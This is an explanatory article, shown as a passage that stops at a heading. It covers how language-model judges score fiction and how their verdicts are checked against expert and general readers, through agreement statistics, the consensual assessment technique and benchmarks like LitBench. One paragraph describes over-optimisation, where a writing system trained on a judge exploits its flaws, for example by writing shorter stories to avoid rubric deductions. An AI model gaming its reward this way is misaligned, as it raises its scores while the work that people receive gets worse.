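# Can automated judges of creative writing be trusted? How to check them with a small panel of experts

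## What an automated judge of writing does, and how agreement is measured

An automated judge of creative writing is a language model that reads stories, poems or literary prose and returns a score, a pass or fail mark, or a choice between two texts. Developers use judges to compare writing systems (language models together with their prompts and settings), to pick the best of several drafts, and to train new models. How far a judge should be trusted depends on which human readers its verdicts match, and how closely. Expert readers, such as published authors, editors and graduates of writing programmes, have professional training in writing or literature. General readers have no such training, and researchers often recruit them online.

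### Why stories have no answer key

A computer can check a mathematical answer against the known solution and run code against a set of tests, but it can't check fiction in either way. One prompt can lead to countless good stories, as Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitBench*, a collection of story pairs for testing judges. Older automatic measures counted the words a text shared with a reference text, which works tolerably well for translation, where good versions resemble each other, but badly for fiction. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) also note in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* that readers' knowledge, skill and taste affect what they find creative.

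So people have to read the texts, and the best-qualified readers are few and expensive. The main obstacle is the number of texts to grade. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories, using a stronger language model in place of the human expert. Full training took up to roughly 100,000 graded samples. An editor who spent five minutes on each would need about four years of full-time work to grade the samples for one training run.

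Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, identify four assumptions behind the enthusiasm for automated judges: that a model can stand in for human judgement, that it is a capable evaluator, that it scales, and that it saves money. Scale and cost explain why developers use judges. Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of experts can test only the first two assumptions.

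### How a judge arrives at a verdict

The most common judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions, called a prompt. In rubric scoring, the prompt lists the qualities to assess and describes what a low or high score looks like on each. *WritingBench* (2025), a benchmark of many kinds of writing task, uses rubric scoring in two steps. A model first reads the task and writes five criteria for it, each with a name, a description and a scoring guide. The judge then reads the response and scores it out of ten on each criterion, giving a reason for each score. The final score is the average of the five. Because the criteria change with the task, a 7 for a sonnet does not measure quite the same thing as a 7 for the opening of a thriller.

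A fixed rubric avoids that problem but creates others. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, applies one rubric to every story. Six merits, including narrative arc and depth of character, together add up to 100 points. Ten faults, including predictability and over-explanation, subtract up to 151. Two open entries let the judge add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric leaves out. These weights are a matter of choice, and different weights would rank some stories differently.

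Many judges have no rubric. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of judges, tested several formats without one: a number from 0 to 100, a label from "very bad" to "very good", and a yes or no to whether the response is good. For the yes/no format, the score was the probability the model gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

In a pairwise comparison, the model sees two texts, labelled A and B, and picks the better one. The order of the texts can affect the verdict, so careful users run each pair twice with the positions swapped. They differ in how they treat a split result, and that choice can affect the agreement figure they publish. Fein and colleagues averaged the judge's performance over the two orders. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, counted a win only when the same text won in both orders and recorded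 everything else as a tie.

Pairwise verdicts have to be combined to rank the systems. The simple method is to calculate each system's win rate. The other common method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how often one system beats the other. Comparing every pair of systems soon becomes impractical (63 systems make 1,953 pairs), so in their comparative format Gera and colleagues compared every system with one fixed opponent.

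A reward model takes its standards from examples. Its developers start from a language model and a large stock of pairs in which people preferred one text to the other, for instance through readers' votes on a story site. In the version that Fein and colleagues describe, they add a final layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number, then adjust the whole model until the preferred text of each pair tends to get the higher number. The link between scores and preferences is again Bradley–Terry:

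predicted chance that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula predicts that two texts with equal scores will each win half the time. A one-point lead for text A raises its predicted win rate to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a single score of 3.1 has no meaning on its own. *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that reward models, unlike pairwise judges, score each text separately, and the text with the higher score wins. The order of the texts therefore can't affect the result.

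Generative reward models are hybrids that learn from the same kind of pairs but write out their verdict, "A" or "B", sometimes after reasoning. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) favours this form for training models to write stories because written reasons give more guidance than a single number.

A user who dislikes a prompted judge's rubric can rewrite it, but a reward model's standards are hard to edit because they come from whoever supplied the preferences and are spread over millions of numerical weights. Rajendhran and colleagues give another reason to choose a prompted judge over a trained one. As the writing system trains, its text can drift away from the kind the reward model learned from, which makes the reward model less reliable.

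### Ranking systems, scoring a text, training a writer

The same judge may be good enough for one job and useless for another, so evidence gathered for one does not carry over.

A benchmark that compares two writing systems needs only the average to be right, so a judge can rank the systems correctly despite many wrong verdicts. Suppose readers prefer system A's story to system B's on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and a judge agrees with them only 65% of the time, whichever system they prefer. The judge picks A on 455 of the 700 prompts where readers preferred A, and on 105 of the 300 where they preferred B. A wins 560 of the 1,000 comparisons, so the ranking is correct, although about one in three of the individual verdicts is wrong.

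Now suppose a second judge is biased toward B's style. It matches the readers on 55% of the prompts where they prefer A and on 95% of those where they prefer B. Overall it agrees with them 67% of the time, slightly more than the first judge. But it gives A only 400 wins, so B ranks first. Gera and colleagues criticize the usual practice of testing judges on single verdicts because the number of errors matters less for a ranking than how they are distributed across the systems.

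To trust a judge for ranking, a user needs evidence that it puts systems in the same order as readers would. The systems in the test should be about as close in quality as the ones the user wants to compare. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which discusses the same problem in search engines, warns that a judge can easily get a good result when the systems differ widely in quality. Almost any judge can tell a frontier model from a weak one, but comparing the top two models is hard.

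When a judge scores a single text, its errors can't average out. A magazine that uses a judge to sift submissions, or a novelist who wants to know whether chapter three works, acts on one verdict per text. The evidence for these uses has to be agreement on individual texts, and it should come from the range of quality that matters for the decision. If the magazine rejects nine stories in ten, the verdicts near the cutoff matter most, and a judge that reliably spots hopeless submissions may be little help there.

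A judge's scores can also be used to train a writing system. In the usual procedure, the system writes several stories for one prompt, the judge scores each, and training makes the system more likely to write like the ones that scored above the group's average. Only the differences between scores matter, so a judge that gives every story three points too many does no harm. If the judge gives every story nine out of ten, however, the system learns nothing, because no story scores above the average. The judge therefore needs to correctly rank several attempts at the same prompt by the same writer, and these may differ very little.

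Training also reinforces the judge's mistakes. If the judge overrates some trick, the system will eventually produce it, be rewarded and repeat it. The judge's scores then keep rising while the writing gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. For example, if a rubric deducts points for faults, the system can score higher by writing shorter stories, which have fewer sentences that could contain faults. Rajendhran and colleagues counter this by scaling their reward by length. Evidence of the judge's accuracy collected before training therefore goes out of date. To account for this, Ye and Benton's procedure has the expert check samples of new output as the system trains against the judge. Training stops when the expert's scores begin to fall, and resumes after the judge has been revised with new expert feedback.

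### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error, which scatters scores from one run to the next, as a failure of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction every time, as a failure of validity.

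Reliability is much easier to test than validity because it requires no human readers. A developer runs the judge several times on the same stories and counts how often the verdict changes. The developer can get most of the way to a good result by reducing the randomness in the model's output. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. As Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) observe in *Reliability without Validity*, a judge that always picks whichever text comes first would pass a repetition test perfectly. A judge that rewards long sentences and melancholy endings could be just as consistent, and that fault would be harder to notice.

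*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that some reliability coefficients borrowed from educational testing can also mislead because they mostly describe the set of texts, so a scorer with no errors could get the same figure as a poor one.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part test of validity. The verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and change when it does. The paper compares a judge that passes only the first part to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The test was designed for scientific claims, but it also applies to fiction. Renaming the heroine shouldn't change a story's score, but cutting the scene that explains why she leaves should lower it. Which edits count as harmless depends on the criterion and the form. For example, moving the line breaks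 does little to a short story but can ruin a poem.

There is no direct measure of literary quality, so in practice we check an automated judge's validity by comparing its verdicts with those of people whose judgement we have reason to trust. The check is only as good as those people's verdicts, and experts disagree with one another.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it makes raters look more consistent than they are. If both raters pass most stories, they will agree most of the time even if they choose which ones to pass at random.

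Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates chance agreement by multiplying the rates at which the two raters use each category, then adding up the products.

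Suppose a judge and an expert each mark 100 stories as pass or fail, and each passes 80:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| **Judge fails** | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 67 passes and 7 fails, so raw agreement is 74%. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, because two raters who each passed 80% of stories at random would both pass a story 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. The table shows that the judge caught only 7 of the 20 stories the expert failed.

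A judge that passed every story unread would do better on raw agreement, with 80%. Its kappa would be exactly 0.

The correction for chance depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If both raters had passed half the stories and still agreed on 74, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.48. Chance agreement is also about 50% in pairwise comparisons without ties, where each side wins about half the time. Kappas from a set of mostly good stories and from a mixed set are therefore not directly comparable, so a report that gives kappa should also give the pass rates.

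Cohen's kappa takes two raters. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to a panel. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still: it copes with any number of raters, with texts that some of them skipped, and with numerical scores. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 stories above, alpha is also about 0.19. Its advantage appears when judges give scores on a scale. Raw agreement treats a 7 and an 8 as a disagreement, just like a 2 and a 9. The version of alpha for numerical scores counts each disagreement as the square of the difference, so the first pair adds 1 and the second adds 49.

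Rank correlation compares the order of two raters' scores rather than the scores themselves. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five writing systems make ten pairs. If the judge's ranking matches the experts' except that two neighbours are swapped, tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Spearman's rho compares positions in the two rankings and gives 0.9 for the same swap. Both measures run from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical order.

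A judge that scores every story two points above the expert has a perfect rank correlation with that expert and a raw agreement of zero. That judge would be ideal for ranking systems or for training, but it would do badly at deciding which stories clear a fixed bar unless someone first subtracted the two points. For training, the correlation has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged, as Ye and Benton do. Pooling all the stories can produce a high correlation merely because some prompts yield better stories than others.

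Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers report these coefficients without an agreed level at which a judge is good enough to use. A kappa of 0.4 between judge and expert is poor if two experts reach 0.8 with each other, but about as high as can be expected if they reach only 0.4.

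## How far expert readers agree with one another

Psychologists have measured agreement between expert readers for decades, and more recent studies have measured it for AI-written fiction. The results give a realistic idea of how often an automated judge could match an expert.

### Rating without a rubric

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way to measure creativity that defines a work as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, points out that this removes the need for explicit criteria. The experts only have to agree that a work is creative, even if they don't know exactly why it strikes them that way.

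Amabile called her procedure the consensual assessment technique. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* lists its main rules: raters must have experience in the field, work alone, see the items in random order, and compare them with each other rather than with an outside standard. The researchers supply no rubric. They calculate how well the experts agreed, and if agreement is high enough, an item's average rating becomes its score.

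In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked ten published poets to rate 205 very short science-fiction poems by college students. The poets read all the poems twice, first to sort them into low, medium and high, and then to score each one from 1 to 6, with roughly equal numbers of poems at each score. They didn't have to explain their scores.

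A 5 from this procedure means only that the poem was among the better ones in its batch. The same poem might get a 2 in a batch of prizewinners. The panel's scores therefore can't be compared directly with those of a judge using a fixed rubric, and rank correlation is a fairer test than raw agreement.

The technique has a high reputation. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, note that creativity researchers consider it a gold standard, although choices of procedure affect its reliability. Panels typically report reliabilities above 0.70, and often above 0.80. These figures are usually Cronbach's alpha, which is not the same measure as Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha estimates how closely the panel's average ratings would correlate with those of another panel of the same size, so it rises as the panel grows. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the relationship:

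reliability of the average of n readers = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single reader, which is roughly the correlation between two readers picked at random. The ten poets had an alpha of 0.83, which implies an r of only 0.33. Any two poets' ratings were only loosely related, and alpha was high because averaging ten sets of ratings cancelled out most of the differences. A project with only one expert, or three, can't expect a reliability of 0.83.

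Even the average of several experts' ratings is sometimes unreliable. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts rated students' haiku, and the agreement coefficient for their average rating was below 0.20, where 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped the ratings. The coefficient also counted differences in strictness as disagreement, so it may understate how much the experts agreed on which haiku were better.

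### Experts and novices

Some researchers have used students in place of experts. Kaufman and colleagues gave the same poems and instructions to 106 college students. A companion study, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009), compared how 106 students and ten published writers rated 203 short stories, each written in ten minutes. The single-reader figures below come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the published results.

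| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of ten experts' average | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of ten students' average | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reliability of all the students' average | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reliability of one expert | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Reliability of one student | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |

One student's rating is a poor guide to what other students think. The average of about a hundred students is very stable, more so than the average of ten poets, but it can still measure something different from what the experts measure. The students' and experts' averages were almost uncorrelated for the poems. For the stories the correlation was much higher, but still below the 0.90 or so that Kaufman and colleagues would want before replacing experts with students.

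They suggest that the gap is smaller for stories because students read more fiction than poetry. If so, general readers may be a tolerable substitute for experts on popular genres but a poor one on forms that few people read. Two studies can't establish that pattern, and both measured creativity in beginners' work rather than literary quality in polished prose.

The level and kind of expertise also matter. In an early study by Amabile, three groups rated collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. The artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with those of art teachers, but at only 0.44 with those of psychologists, who knew about children rather than art. Kaufman and colleagues note that the most distinguished experts may not be the best raters of beginners' work. For student poems, a creative writing teacher who reads them every week may be a better choice than a prizewinning poet.

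### Fourteen yes-or-no tests for stories

Amabile's technique yields a score without a reason, so it does little to show what is wrong with a story. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried to break the overall impression into parts. They borrowed four headings from the long-established Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Eight people with a background in creative writing, including novelists, professors and students on writing programmes, proposed 126 measures under these headings, which the researchers merged into 14 yes-or-no questions. For example, readers judge whether the ending feels natural and earned, whether the story's turns are both surprising and appropriate, and whether the story works on more than one level of meaning.

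Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models of the time (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3) each wrote a version of all twelve, at similar length, from one-sentence plot summaries. An expert read the four versions of a story in shuffled order, without knowing who or what had written them, and gave a short reason for every answer. Three experts read each story, which produced 2,016 verdicts. The work took about half an hour and cost $20 per story.

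Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.41 across the 14 tests and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. About four verdicts in ten were passes, so a kappa of 0.41 means that two experts gave the same answer roughly 70% of the time. Even with identical questions and a written explanation of each, experts often disagreed about whether a particular ending was earned. (Language models that took the same tests matched the experts hardly better than chance.)

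The experts agreed more on how many tests a story passed than on which ones. Their totals, out of 14, correlated at 0.69. Two readers can fail a story on different tests and still give it the same total, and adding up 14 answers cancels some of the error in each. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend that one expert apply all 14 tests to a story rather than splitting them between experts.

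The choice of stories probably raised agreement among the experts. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests on average, while the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. An expert who could only tell the two kinds apart would still have agreed with the others on much of the total. Kaufman and colleagues expect a wider range of quality to raise agreement for this reason. The same experts would probably agree less on stories by today's best models, which are much closer to each other in quality.

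### Expert and general readers on the same prose

The largest comparison of expert and general readers, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), used excerpts of up to 450 words. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three language models received the same instructions and sample passages. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the author's complete works.

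Readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task that included the author's original passage, the one closer to the author's style. Three of the 28 writers and about 20 of 516 college-educated general readers judged each pair, for a total of 10,920 judgments. No writer judged their own work. The table gives Fleiss's kappa within each group.

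| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |

General readers agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers required a written reason for every choice and excluded readers who rushed or used AI to write their reasons.

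Experts and general readers also leaned in opposite directions. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports majority votes from the same experiment, with 131 general readers. When the AI had only received a prompt, experts judged the human excerpt better written in 83% of pairs, and general readers did so in 44%. In the larger sample, general readers clearly favoured the prompted AI on quality and had no significant preference on style. A developer who validated a judge against experts would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one who validated it against general readers.

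Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. They chose the AI excerpt as better written in 62% of pairs and as closer to the author's style in 81%. General readers also preferred it, in 69% of pairs for writing quality and 80% for style. The experts had therefore preferred human writing only over AI text produced without fine-tuning, and a judge that had learned that preference as a general rule would have failed on text from the fine-tuned models.

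The experts' agreement on quality was 0.41 for the prompted excerpts and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. Some of their agreement on the prompted excerpts might have come from a shared ability to recognise AI prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of those excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, yet the experts agreed more about the fine-tuned ones. This is fairly good evidence that they share some standard of quality beyond a dislike of machine-sounding prose, though it rests on 90 pairs with three expert readers each.

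### Noise or taste

Two readers may disagree because one was tired, or because the texts were so close that the choice was arbitrary. Averaging their judgments removes this noise. But they may also disagree because they want different things from a story, and then averaging discards real information about their tastes.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno argue in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) that much of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. They combined five collections of human and AI stories, with ratings by 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, readability, variety of themes and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a statistical model that used differences in these features to predict which of two texts the reader had rated higher. They then grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in each reader's model.

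The readers fell into two groups that largely matched expertise, although the grouping procedure had no information about who was an expert. Most general readers were in a group whose preferences depended on sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability. Most critics and professional writers were in the other, where variety of themes, rhetorical devices and emotional movement mattered more. Creative writing students were divided between the two.

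The groups mostly read different texts, which weakens this evidence. One set of general readers rated film synopses of about 80 words, while the experts read *New Yorker* stories and a professional novelist's synopses, both alongside AI versions. A feature can predict readers' preferences only if it varies among the texts they read, so the grouping may partly reflect differences in the texts rather than in the readers.

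Studies in which both groups read the same texts are more convincing, and the poems are the clearest case. Random error lowers the correlation between two averages even when both measure the same thing. The highest correlation they can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for the poets and the students is √(0.83 × 0.94), or 0.88. The actual correlation was 0.22, so random error explains very little of the disagreement between them. For the stories, the limit was 0.92 and the actual correlation was 0.71, which suggests a good deal of shared taste and some real difference.

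The readers' explanations in the excerpt experiment are consistent with this. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, characters' inner lives and particular images. Two experts who preferred the same excerpt sometimes cited the same phrase.

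General readers can have a preference as a group even when their agreement with one another is low. Suppose each reader picks the AI text at random 57% of the time, whatever the pair. Two readers will agree on 51% of pairs, and kappa will be zero, but the lean toward AI will be clear over thousands of verdicts. A judge could learn that lean and still be no help in predicting which of two particular stories a general reader would like.

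It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement among experts is taste. The 28 writers were between 25 and 35, all lived in the United States, and nearly all had gone through the same kind of programme, so some of their agreement may come from that training. A panel that also included genre editors, or critics from another literary tradition, might well agree less.

### The agreement ceiling

If experts disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest score a perfect judge could get against a given set of human verdicts.

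Take pairwise comparisons. Assume that each pair has a shared preference, meaning a text that experts would choose if nothing led them astray, and that each reader matches it with the same probability, a. Readers err independently. Two readers then agree when both match the shared preference or both miss it:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two readers agree on 70% of pairs, each picks the shared preference about 82% of the time (a ≈ 0.82), since 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.70. (When each side wins half the time, 70% agreement is a kappa of 0.40, almost exactly the experts' kappa for the quality of prompted AI text.) A perfect judge always picks the shared preference, so it agrees with a single reader about 82% of the time.

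A majority vote of three readers is a better target because two readers can outvote the third's mistake. All three match the shared preference on 54% of pairs, and exactly two do on another 37%. The majority therefore matches it on 91% of pairs, so even a perfect judge agrees with the majority on only 91%.

| Two readers agree on | Each matches the shared preference on | Perfect judge against one reader | Perfect judge against a majority of three |
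|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 66% | 73% |
| 60% | 72% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Because of this ceiling, a judge that agrees with individual experts on 75% of pairs may be wrong on fewer than a quarter of them. If the experts agree with each other on 70% of pairs, the judge agrees with a typical expert more often than another expert would. Under the same assumptions, it picks the shared preference on about 90% of pairs.

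These ceilings are best cases, because they assume that every pair is equally hard. If readers instead all agree on 40% of pairs and choose at random on the other 60%, two readers still agree on 70% of pairs, since they match by chance on half of the random ones. But the best possible judge then also scores only 70%, whether against one reader or a majority of three, because no judge can predict random choices. Real sets of texts probably fall between these two cases, so 70% agreement between readers implies a ceiling of 70% to 82% against one reader, and 70% to 91% against a majority of three. Three readers' votes per pair don't show where in that range the ceiling lies, because both cases produce the same number of unanimous votes and two-to-one splits.

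For scores, the highest correlation a judge can have with readers depends on how reliable the readers' ratings are. If two readers' ratings correlate at 0.4, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three readers a reliability of (3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.67. A judge's maximum correlation with that average is the square root of 0.67, or 0.82. This is the same rule used for the poems, with the judge's own reliability set to 1. The maximum against a single reader is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63. For the totals on the 14 story tests, where experts correlated at 0.69, the maximum is 0.83 against one expert and 0.93 against the average of three.

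This arithmetic assumes that readers share one underlying preference. Suppose instead that a panel is drawn from two equally common camps, one preferring spare prose and the other ornate prose. Readers always judge according to their camp's taste, but the camps disagree on 60% of pairs. Two readers picked at random would then agree on 70% of pairs, as before. The formula would put the ceiling against one reader at 82% and count the rest as human error, although no reader has made an error. A judge given each reader's camp could match that reader every time, while one that had to give everyone the same verdicts could average no more than 70%.

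A majority vote also fails when readers fall into two camps, because whichever camp has two of the panel's three readers decides every disputed pair. If the readers were just noisy, two separate panels of three would reach the same majority verdict on 84% of pairs. With two camps they would agree on only 70%, the same as two individual readers. Coin-toss pairs would also give 70%, but the readers who side together would then change from pair to pair, whereas members of a camp side together every time. Having readers judge some pairs again a few weeks later would also help tell the two apart, because a reader with a firm taste repeats the verdict and a reader who was guessing often doesn't. If the camps are real, recruiting more readers gives a steadier average, but that average still depends on which tastes the recruiter brought in.

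## Judges tested against readers' votes

The largest tests of automated judges use readers' votes from story websites, because researchers can collect these in bulk, while expert verdicts are scarce. Fein and colleagues took their votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post story ideas, others write the stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. The forum has 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories, most of them by amateurs.

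### How LitBench turns upvotes into verdicts

The simplest approach is to pair a popular story with an unpopular one. *StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) paired stories from the same forum that had at least 50 upvotes with stories that had none, and its trained model picked the popular story in 74% of pairs. But upvotes depend on more than quality, since a story posted an hour after the prompt has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day. A judge can also score well on such lopsided pairs without being much use on close ones.

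Fein and colleagues therefore filtered more strictly. They kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and between 50 and about 1,500 words. They then paired stories written for the same prompt, requiring the losing story to have at least 25% fewer upvotes than the winner. The winner also had to have been posted later, so that its lead couldn't come from having had more time to collect votes.

The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always choosing it. The researchers discarded pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one, whether the difference in length was small or large.

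This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 onwards, which makes it less likely that the judges had already been trained on the test stories. The average test story is 550 words long.

Fein and colleagues found that a small reward model did better when trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs than on larger sets with less filtering. With 395,000 pairs chosen without the timing rule, its accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65%. With a million pairs chosen using the timing rule but not balanced for length, it reached 70%, but it mostly picked whichever story was longer.

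### How the judges scored

The researchers wrote six sets of instructions for the prompted judges and used 500 training pairs to choose the best set for each family of models. Three sets asked the judge to pick the better piece of writing, and the other three asked it to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. The table shows how often each judge picked the story with more upvotes. Guessing would score 50%.

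| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model that gives a score (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Generative reward model, written reasons first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 60% |
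| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

With 2,480 pairs, these figures have a margin of error of about two points either way, or slightly more because some stories appear in more than one pair. The trained models' five-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Training also mattered more than size. A small Llama model did only slightly better than a coin toss when prompted, but one of the same size beat every commercial model after training.

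These results show that something in the text of a story predicts its popularity, and that a model can learn it from examples. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, have since pushed the score higher. They trained judges on the LitBench pairs plus 6,000 pairs of short greetings, and their best, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, went from 69% before training to 81% after. Their smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, went from 48% to 73%, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (The paper's caption describes these figures as agreement with other companies' models. But the scores it lists for Claude and GPT-4.1 are identical to those of Fein and colleagues, so the measure is almost certainly agreement with Reddit's votes.)

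Reward models built for general use do less well. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six open ones, which scored between 57% and 70% on LitBench. Their own best judge, trained on a broad mixture that included some LitBench pairs, also reached 70%.

None of the leading commercial models of late 2026 appears to have a published LitBench score. The 73% figure is for prompted judges from early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

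### Does it help to give reasons first?

In LitBench, the generative reward model's agreement with readers' votes dropped from 78% to 72% when it had to write out its reasons before giving a verdict. Reasoning first usually helps models in mathematics and programming, but Fein and colleagues conclude that it adds noise when a model judges the quality of a narrative.

A narrower explanation is that the model may have learned to argue like a weaker judge. It learned to give reasons by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, whose own verdicts matched the votes only 70% of the time. The drop in agreement from giving reasons also shrank as the models grew, and the reasoning version reached 74%.

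Later results suggest that written reasoning can help judges. The judges trained by Wei and colleagues write a list of criteria suited to the prompt before they choose. The best of them scored higher than any judge in the original study, but there is no version without the criteria to compare it with, so it is hard to know how much they contributed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Models that reasoned in writing were right on 82% of the pairs, compared with 53% for those that only gave a score. The drop in LitBench is better treated as a finding about one training recipe than as a reason to stop judges from explaining their choices.

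### New stories written by AI

People wrote all the LitBench stories, but most users want a judge for AI output. In a follow-up study, Fein and colleagues tested whether their reward model also worked on AI-written stories. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the reward model scored them. Then 46 non-experts, recruited online in the US and the UK, compared the highest-scoring story for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Each pair got 10 to 13 verdicts.

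When shown the texts that the reward model ranked highest and lowest out of 64, the raters preferred the highest-ranked one 56.4% of the time. That is a small lead for what should be the easiest comparison for the model. The figure is also imprecise. With around 460 verdicts, the margin of error would be nearly five points even if all the verdicts were independent, and they weren't, because they came from only 40 pairs and 46 people.

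Still, 56.4% may be better than it looks. In the excerpt experiment described earlier, general readers had a kappa of about 0.1 for writing quality, so two of them agreed on roughly 55% of pairs. If the raters here were similar, the highest agreement a judge could reach with them would be between 55% and 66%, and the reward model could be close to that limit or well short of it. The study would have been more informative if it had reported how often the raters agreed with one another.

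In an earlier version of the paper, Fein and colleagues also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these new stories. Forty pairs are too few to tell a useless judge from a mediocre one, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge scoring 73% on human stories will do as well on AI stories.

Larger tests give more reason for caution. Fein and colleagues tried their best reward model on five other sets of writing comparisons, mostly of AI text and edited drafts, and it scored between 47% and 67%. One set contains 1,959 votes from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. The reward model matched 54% of those votes. Both the texts and the voters had changed, so it isn't clear which lowered the score. The judges that Li and colleagues tested on the same votes also scored low, between 53% and 65%.

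*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,133 items. In each, the judge must pick the best of four stories, most of them by AI. Guessing would score 25%. The best prompted judge, GPT-4o, scored 66%, and a reward model trained for the task scored 75%. However, four language models made the initial rankings of the AI stories. People ranked these stories from scratch only where the models strongly disagreed, and otherwise checked the models' choice. A high score on this test therefore partly measures agreement with other language models.

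### What an upvote measures

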